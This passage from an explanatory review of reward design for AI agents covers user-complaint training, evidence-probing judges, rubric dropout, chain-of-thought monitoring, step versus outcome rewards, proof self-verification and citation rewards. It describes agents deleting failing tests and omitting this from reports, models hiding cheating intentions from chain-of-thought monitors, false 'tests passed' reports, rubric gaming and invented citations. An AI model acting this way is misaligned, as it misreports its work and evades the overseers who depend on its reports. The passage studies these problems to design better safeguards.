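Misunderstandings account for about one complaint in five and are the clearest case for raising assumptions early. Complaints about overreach followed only about 1.3 per cent of rounds (6.3 per cent of the 20 per cent that drew complaints). That figure is probably too low, because each complaint is recorded under only one reason and the first three in the table take priority. If a user objects to a broken feature and an unwanted edit in the same message, the complaint is counted only in the first row.

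One advantage of user feedback over a hand-written bonus for asking is that it contains some information about how to balance stopping too often against acting too soon. The same engineers complained about needless stops and about edits made before they had settled on an approach.

### Training on complaints

One way to use these labels is to fine-tune a model on the conversations and give less weight to the passages that users rejected, but the results are sensitive to the weight chosen. With every passage at full weight, the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks was 41.8 per cent. Reducing rejected passages to a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1, and dropping them altogether gave 37.2. Rejected responses still contain a lot of competent work, and the model learns less from that work when their weight is reduced.

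Lower weights can't teach a model to avoid anything. The team's main method, Span-KTO, does so by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For each passage S that a user approved or rejected, it computes

r(S) = sum over the tokens in S of [log P_new(token) − log P_old(token)]

which is positive if training has made the passage more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

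approved passage: −σ(β(r − z))

rejected passage: −σ(−β(r − z))

up to constant weights. Here z is a running average of r, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose training makes each token of a 1,000-token rejected passage 10 per cent less likely. Then r is about −105, and with the team's β of 0.01 and z at 0, the loss falls from −0.50 to −0.74. Neutral passages go through ordinary fine-tuning.

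Span-KTO scored 59.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2 per cent for plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, the scores were 28.1 and 14.8 per cent. The team report the best checkpoint from each run, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the methods, but the gains appear on all five benchmarks they tried.

Conduct improved most on the tasks that the model failed. On those tasks, a judge model's scores rose by 34.5 per cent for efficiency and 26.5 per cent for communication, with smaller improvements on misunderstanding and overreach.

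### What users fail to notice

The absence of complaints is weak evidence that the work is sound, although a complaint is good evidence of a fault. The owner of the customer database, for example, might open the exported file, see a list of customers and ask for the next feature. Labels based on that response would record approval or nothing at all, even if the agent had silently left out the archived customers and reformatted two other files.

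The team's data can't show how much users missed. The labelling model rated 98.9 per cent of the users' evaluations as reasonable, but an evaluation can be reasonable even if the user missed a fault. Half the conversations ended within three rounds and 90 per cent within eight, so they would not include a fault that appeared a month later. These users were also senior engineers, who probably notice more than most people.

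Such feedback could discourage honest reports. Suppose an agent leaves part of its work untested. The user might object half the time if the agent admits this, but only when a fault shows up, say one time in ten, if it keeps quiet. Training on complaints would then favour keeping quiet. Nobody has reported this happening in the Qwen Team's experiments, and their method limits the danger because the model learns from a fixed set of old conversations and can't try new ways to avoid complaints. The team hope to move towards learning continuously from live users, which would remove that protection.

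### A judge that looks for evidence

Similarly, when an agent operates desktop software, the last screenshots may not show its judge whether a file was saved or a setting changed. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide what evidence is missing and when it has enough.

The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five conditions for success. It marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any condition is violated, the verdict is failure. If none is violated but some are unresolved, a second model called the probe operates the application to check them, for up to two rounds of 15 steps. The judge is instructed not to treat words such as "Done" or "saved" in the agent's record as evidence by themselves.

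The judge's choice of what to check makes a large difference. One task required speaker's notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as judge without special training, requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge had the probe look for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

Only the judge learns, and its reward depends on whether its verdict matches a program that checks the real outcome.

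| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right with probability p from the screenshots alone and with probability p′ after probing. Its average reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without probing and p′ − 0.3 with it, so probing pays when

p′ > 1.7p − 0.4

If a probe would remove all doubt (p′ = 1), the judge should use one whenever its confidence is below about 82 per cent.

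The schedule has a small loophole, because a very unsure judge could gain from a probe that reveals nothing. When p′ = p, probing still raises the expected reward if p is below about 0.57, since the schedule penalises a wrong verdict less after a probe. The trained judge showed no sign of having learned to do this, and it probed less often than the untrained one.

On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the checking programs 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.7 per cent for the same model before training. With probing switched off, the trained judge's agreement fell to 74.1 per cent. It also did better than the untrained model on phone and web tasks, which it had not been trained on, though by just over one point on the web tasks.

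Wang and colleagues then trained another agent using only the judge's rewards, and compared this with a separate run that used the untrained judge.

| During the agent's training | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the checking programs | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| False-negative rate (successes judged as failures) | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| How often the judge tried to probe | 5.70% | 4.28% |

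Fewer successful attempts went unrewarded, which reduces one source of misleading updates. But the trained judge still disagreed with the programs on 18.6 per cent of attempts. False negatives and unresolved verdicts can account for at most 5 points of that, so more than one attempt in eight was a failure that the judge accepted. A policy can learn to exploit these errors. The judge also rarely probed during this training, so much of its advantage over the untrained version probably came from reading the screenshots better.

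The agent improved modestly. Before training, it solved 43.9 per cent of 280 tasks at least once in four tries. It solved 45.7 per cent after training with the untrained judge and 47.1 per cent after training with the trained judge. The difference between the two judges is four tasks, and each result comes from one run.

### Signs of good conduct without the conduct

A reward for good conduct has to be based on some visible sign of it, and a model can learn to produce the sign without the conduct. This has happened in several studies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judges scoring them against a rubric. The researchers responded by adding criteria against this to the rubric.

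*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions and evaluated their answers with a second, stronger judge that was not used for the reward. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The same shortened rubric applies to all attempts at a question, so their scores remain comparable. Leaving out 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best.

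Leaving out some rubric criteria during training makes the rubric harder to exploit but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it. If the trainer leaves out every criterion equally often, a criterion that is easy to fake keeps the same share of the reward on average. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the complementary approach of repairing defects in the rubric before training.

The evidence is uneven across the kinds of conduct that a trainer might reward in an agent.

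| What the reward is for | How a model could earn it emptily | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful steps | Repeating a search command | Observed in training by Sun and colleagues |
| A well-made web page | Writing longer code | Observed in training by the Qwen Team |
| Meeting a rubric | Adding a self-evaluation | Observed in training, on written answers |
| Asking the user | Asking when the request is clear | Partly observed with CIGAsk |
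| Checking the work | Running a test that cannot fail | Expected |
| Admitting faults | Admitting trivial ones and omitting serious ones | Expected |

The model trained with CIGAsk's reward for informative questions also asked more often about clear requests, even though it was penalised for doing so. It may have been gaming the reward or simply bad at judging when to ask.

Reports written for the judge fall between the two groups. The evidence for them is OpenAI's explanation of o3's false claims, which is a developer's diagnosis of a finished model rather than a controlled experiment.

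A trainer can reduce the reward for empty conduct by basing it on what the conduct achieves. For example, the trainer could run the agent's own test on the sound code and on a deliberately broken copy, and reward the test only if it passes on the first and fails on the second. If the broken copy mishandles commas, a test that exports three customers whose names contain no commas would pass on both and earn no reward. The agent could still learn to write tests for only the kinds of fault that the trainer plants.

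### Keeping private reasoning away from the grader

A judge could catch some of this by reading the agent's chain of thought. In the Transluce study, the agent that deleted a failing test mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its report. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a GPT-4o monitor detected reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

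Problems arise when the agent's reasoning affects its reward. Suppose two attempts both falsely report that all tests passed. The reasoning in the first admits that the agent never ran them, while the reasoning in the second doesn't mention the tests. A grader that relies on the reasoning might give the first attempt 0 and the second 1, so their advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. Training then makes the admission less likely without making the false report less likely. A grader that compares the report with the command log gives both attempts 0, so training doesn't favour either attempt's reasoning.

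OpenAI's researchers observed this effect in the same 2025 work. When they penalised an agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, after enough training it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitoring, because models may learn to write misleading reasoning. OpenAI now depends more on being able to monitor its models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, or safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's researchers describe monitorability as a core part of these safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states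 its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it.

Developers have accidentally broken this rule. Graders read the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function.

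A model's reasoning may not stay informative even if it is hidden from the grader. An outcome reward still acts on every token in an attempt, including the reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning reveals. They also found that better base models can do more without written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If that happens, a reward based on logged commands, test results and users' replies would still work, but one that relies on candid reasoning would not.

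## Rewarding evidence in mathematics, search and research

In mathematics, the reader often wants the written working. A proof has no final answer to check, and a pupil who reaches 14 through two mistakes that cancel out hasn't solved the problem. Researchers therefore compared step rewards with answer rewards in mathematics first, before coding agents were common.

### Right answers with faulty working

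In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Bottman and Oblomkov later used. They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and, among correctly answered problems, the share with at least one wrong step. People judged the steps on 200 problems per model.

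Outcome training had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The main process method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and the final answer was either the most common one or one selected using a reward model trained to predict whether a solution is right.

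| Training | How it chose an answer | Wrong answers | Faulty working behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

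The two kinds of training gave similar answers, but the working behind them was faulty more often after outcome training. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent falls to 7.9 if both raters have to find a mistake and rises to 31.7 if one is enough. The study has no figure for the same model's working before outcome training, so it can't show whether that training made the working worse or merely failed to improve it. When the model learned from human solutions first, further training on final answers barely changed the share with faulty working (from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent).

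Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers made predictions that agreed more closely with people's labels of whether each step was correct than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder competition problems. They had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A single low estimate therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give a score of about 0.09.

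The reward model trained on step labels chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, it chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for picking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels still gave better results. Part of the gap came from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as correct.

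Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether a policy trained with it would learn to exploit it. *VeriGate* (2026) also raises this danger. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step with a program instead of a reward model, which is possible only when the step is in a form the program can test.

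### Paying a proof writer to grade itself

In January 2025, DeepSeek listed step-scoring models among its unsuccessful attempts. Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge to score whole proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, then used it to train a model that writes such proofs.

The judge, which they call the verifier, gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward during training depended on how close its score s′ came to theirs:

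R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. On a held-out set, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores. The meta-verifier also produced these ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

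The proof writer had a fault familiar from coding agents. When asked to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore covers both the proof and the self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and R_meta is the mark for the writer's analysis. The table shows the reward when the format is correct and the analysis earns full marks.

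| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer scores itself 1 | Writer scores itself 0.5 | Writer scores itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, an accurate self-assessment earns the highest reward. A failed proof with an honest assessment earns only 0.24, so the model still gains far more by finding and repairing the fault before it finishes. The scheme also provides a training signal when every proof in a group fails. If the self-assessment for one of four failed attempts acknowledges the fatal flaw and the other three report success, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and the attempt with the honest assessment gets an advantage of +0.18 in the simplest form of GRPO.

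This depends on the verifier catching the flaw. Suppose it passes a fatally flawed proof as perfect with probability m. Claiming success then earns an average reward of m, while admitting the flaw earns 0.76m + 0.24(1 − m). Admitting the flaw earns more only if m is below one half, so the verifier must keep catching most such flaws as the writer improves.

To keep the verifier improving, Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. If enough analyses confirmed the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no run found a genuine problem, the label was 1. They sent the remaining proofs to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling altogether. The researchers say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

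The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. The model used a great deal of computation to achieve them. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

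The self-assessments were also useful, since the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs of problems it could not fully solve. But the experiments include no version trained without the 0.24 of the reward given for self-assessment, so it is unclear how much that part contributed to the result.

Later work has tried to give such judges a firmer basis. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. It then trains a verifier on those labels that reads only ordinary mathematical language. This needs fewer expert labels than the first rounds of *DeepSeekMath-V2* and relies less on one model's assessment of another.

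### Reasoning that the answer does not need

A model can also write out its reasoning without using it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often outcome training leads to this. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning short at each point and forces the model to answer:

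CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.2 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.14 with natural logarithms.

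The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning to the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can leave out steps and still pass.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithms. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. On a task about rearranging a matrix, for instance, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

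Both measures most likely ended low on some tasks because the model didn't need the reasoning. On those tasks, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. Reasoning the model doesn't need has no effect on an outcome reward, just as a completion report has none. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

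Yu and colleagues then added one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome + SR, or reward = outcome + CIR

Either addition generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as outcome training alone. Such direct comparisons of rewards on the same model are rare for the kinds of conduct discussed here. To check that the model wasn't raising SR by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also deleted any paraphrase of the question before testing, and the gains remained.

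Another possible loophole in the CIR reward is that it averages over the whole text, so a model can raise it by putting the decisive step later. In the example above, moving the jump from halfway to nine tenths of the way through raises CIR from 0.14 to about 0.25, even if the added text is filler. Deleting paraphrases of the question would not prevent this. Both rewards also score the reasoning directly, so they carry the risk that led OpenAI to avoid grading reasoning.

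Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples before the outcome training also worked. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, the researchers used 64 worked explanations from o3-mini. CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 with the examples, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without them.

### Rewarding search agents for their sources

A search agent can show its evidence by citing the pages it used. The experiments described earlier rewarded search agents for stopping when they lacked evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead rewarded them for the evidence behind a correct answer.

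Each training question requires a chain of facts to answer. An invented example is "In which town was the architect of the museum that owns this painting born?" Before training, a language model splits each question into statements: the museum owns the painting, the architect designed the museum, and the architect was born in the town. After each attempt, a judge model checks whether the agent's final response names the museum, the architect and the town, whether the pages it cites support each statement, and whether each supported statement links to the final answer through other supported statements.

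Without the last check, the agent could easily satisfy the second statement by citing a page about any museum and its architect.

The evidence score is the share of statements that pass all three checks, divided by the highest share in the group. The full reward is

R = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × evidence score

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the best attempt in a group supports four statements out of five, a correct attempt that supports two earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documents it.

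The next table shows average accuracy across four sets of difficult search questions. The agents were trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens and tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000.

| Model and room | Fine-tuned on examples | Then outcome reward | Then outcome and citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 22.8% | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
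| 30 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| 30 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |

The citation reward therefore raised accuracy. Under the outcome reward alone, agents searched less and less and learned to answer from the last few facts in a question without checking the rest. This worked well enough within the training limit, but it left them unable to benefit from a higher one.

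The researchers also compared the three 30-billion-parameter agents on questions that all of them answered correctly. Each question had about ten statements, of which the fine-tuned agent supported and linked 4.5 on average. The average was 4.0 after outcome training and 5.2 after training with the citation reward. The fall from 4.5 to 4.0 is one of the few direct measurements of an outcome reward reducing the evidence behind correct answers, though it is small and a judge model counted the statements. Even the best agent left about half the statements without a complete chain of evidence.

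Accuracy depended heavily on rewarding evidence only when the answer was correct. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues also gave the evidence reward to wrong answers, the smaller model's average accuracy with the longer limit was 27.1 per cent, worse than with no citation reward. In groups with few correct answers, well-documented wrong answers received positive advantages. In the reasoning study, rewarding clear reasoning behind wrong answers did not reduce accuracy, so the danger may depend on how often the model succeeds.

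A long research report has no single correct answer to serve as this kind of gate. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write such reports with a weighted sum:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

To build each rubric, the researchers collect documents on a topic and break it into smaller questions that the documents answer. They then write both the research request and the rubric from that material, so the rubric doesn't require facts the agent couldn't find. The citation part scores how well the cited sources support each claim. The agent matched or beat a similar one, DR Tulu, using about a thirteenth as much computing time for reinforcement learning. The reported comparisons test the method of building rubrics, so they don't show what the citation part contributed.

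Search agents can also receive credit for individual steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a judge that scores both a step's logic and whether the retrieved passages support its claims.

### Padded and invented citations

In *Chaining the Evidence*, the judge checks each statement against all the cited pages together. An extra page can only add support, so an agent could gain by citing everything it had opened. The researchers limit this by counting at most 20 web addresses. Their best agent cited an average of only 4.3 pages on the questions they examined, so there is no sign that it padded its lists. But the reward does not require a citation to appear beside the claim it supports, so a reader may still have to search the pages.

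A reward that also penalises useless citations would discourage padding directly. Suppose a report makes ten claims, each with one source that supports it. Adding 20 irrelevant sources leaves the share of supported claims at 100 per cent but reduces the share of citations that support a claim from 100 to 33 per cent. A reward that multiplies the two shares would fall by two thirds.

A citation reward can easily measure form instead of content. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained agents to write and answer peer reviews. The reviewer's citation score rose from −0.93 to 0.82 in the first 100 training steps and then levelled off. The paper attributes the rise to simple rules, such as matching each citation to the reference list and removing duplicates. A model can follow these rules and still cite a paper that doesn't support the claim.

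*ATTRICITE* (2026) gives an agent a passage from a published paper with one citation missing and rewards it for finding the paper the author cited. The agent has to choose from papers it has retrieved from a scholarly index, which prevents it from inventing references. The reward assumes that the author chose a suitable source, and it gives no credit for a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

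Without such a restriction, models seem to have a strong tendency to invent citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models, some before and some after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained models invented citations far more often than those without this training (56.7 per cent against 4.8 per cent). Asking for citations sharply increased the invention of citations only in the trained models, and a general request for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

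Naboulsi also built a judge that uses only surface features of the citations. It preferred the trained models' answers 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A reward from such a judge would encourage both padding and invented citations. Naboulsi never changed a reward, so the study doesn't show that this happened in the models' own training. Models that have learned to follow instructions might supply something that looks like a source simply because the user asked for one. Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase invention most where a real source was hardest to find, but this did not happen.

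### What can serve as a certificate

These rewards all depend on evidence that the agent can produce and someone else can check. The table compares what each kind of evidence establishes when the check works.

| Evidence | What the check establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant |
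| Written proof approved by a judge model | The judge found no serious gap | Gaps that the judge misses |
| Cited source | The source exists and, according to the judge, supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether others contradict it |
| Passing test | The code works on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and changes elsewhere in the project |
| Counterexample | The code fails on one input | Whether it has other faults |
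| User's answer | What the user says they want | Whether the user has thought of everything, and whether the agent then does it |

Research agents draw on several of these at once, and their developers often release too little for anyone to check the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent. Physical experiments give stronger evidence than a model's opinion, but their results also need interpretation. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of new materials, but critics later questioned how it had identified them.

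Ding and colleagues rank formal proof checkers highest as a source of verification and put human judgement near the bottom, close to the opinions of models, whereas the Qwen Team call users the most faithful verifiers. The two rankings are compatible, because a person may be a poor judge of whether a long proof is valid and still be the best authority on what they asked for.

Some claims have no certificate. An agent can cite a page to show that a study exists, but no page can prove that it searched properly and found nothing. Rewarding the claim "There is no evidence for this" without a check therefore encourages bluffing, as does rewarding the verdict CORRECT on a program without one. A log of the searches would show how thoroughly the agent had searched, but not what it had missed. None of these studies trained an agent on that kind of claim.

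The export button needs more than one kind of evidence. A formal proof could establish that the file contains every active customer exactly once, and a test could show that a comma in a company name doesn't break the file. Only the owner can say whether archived customers belong in it. An agent could supply all three kinds of evidence and still reformat two unrelated files, so a reward for evidence would need a separate check on scope.
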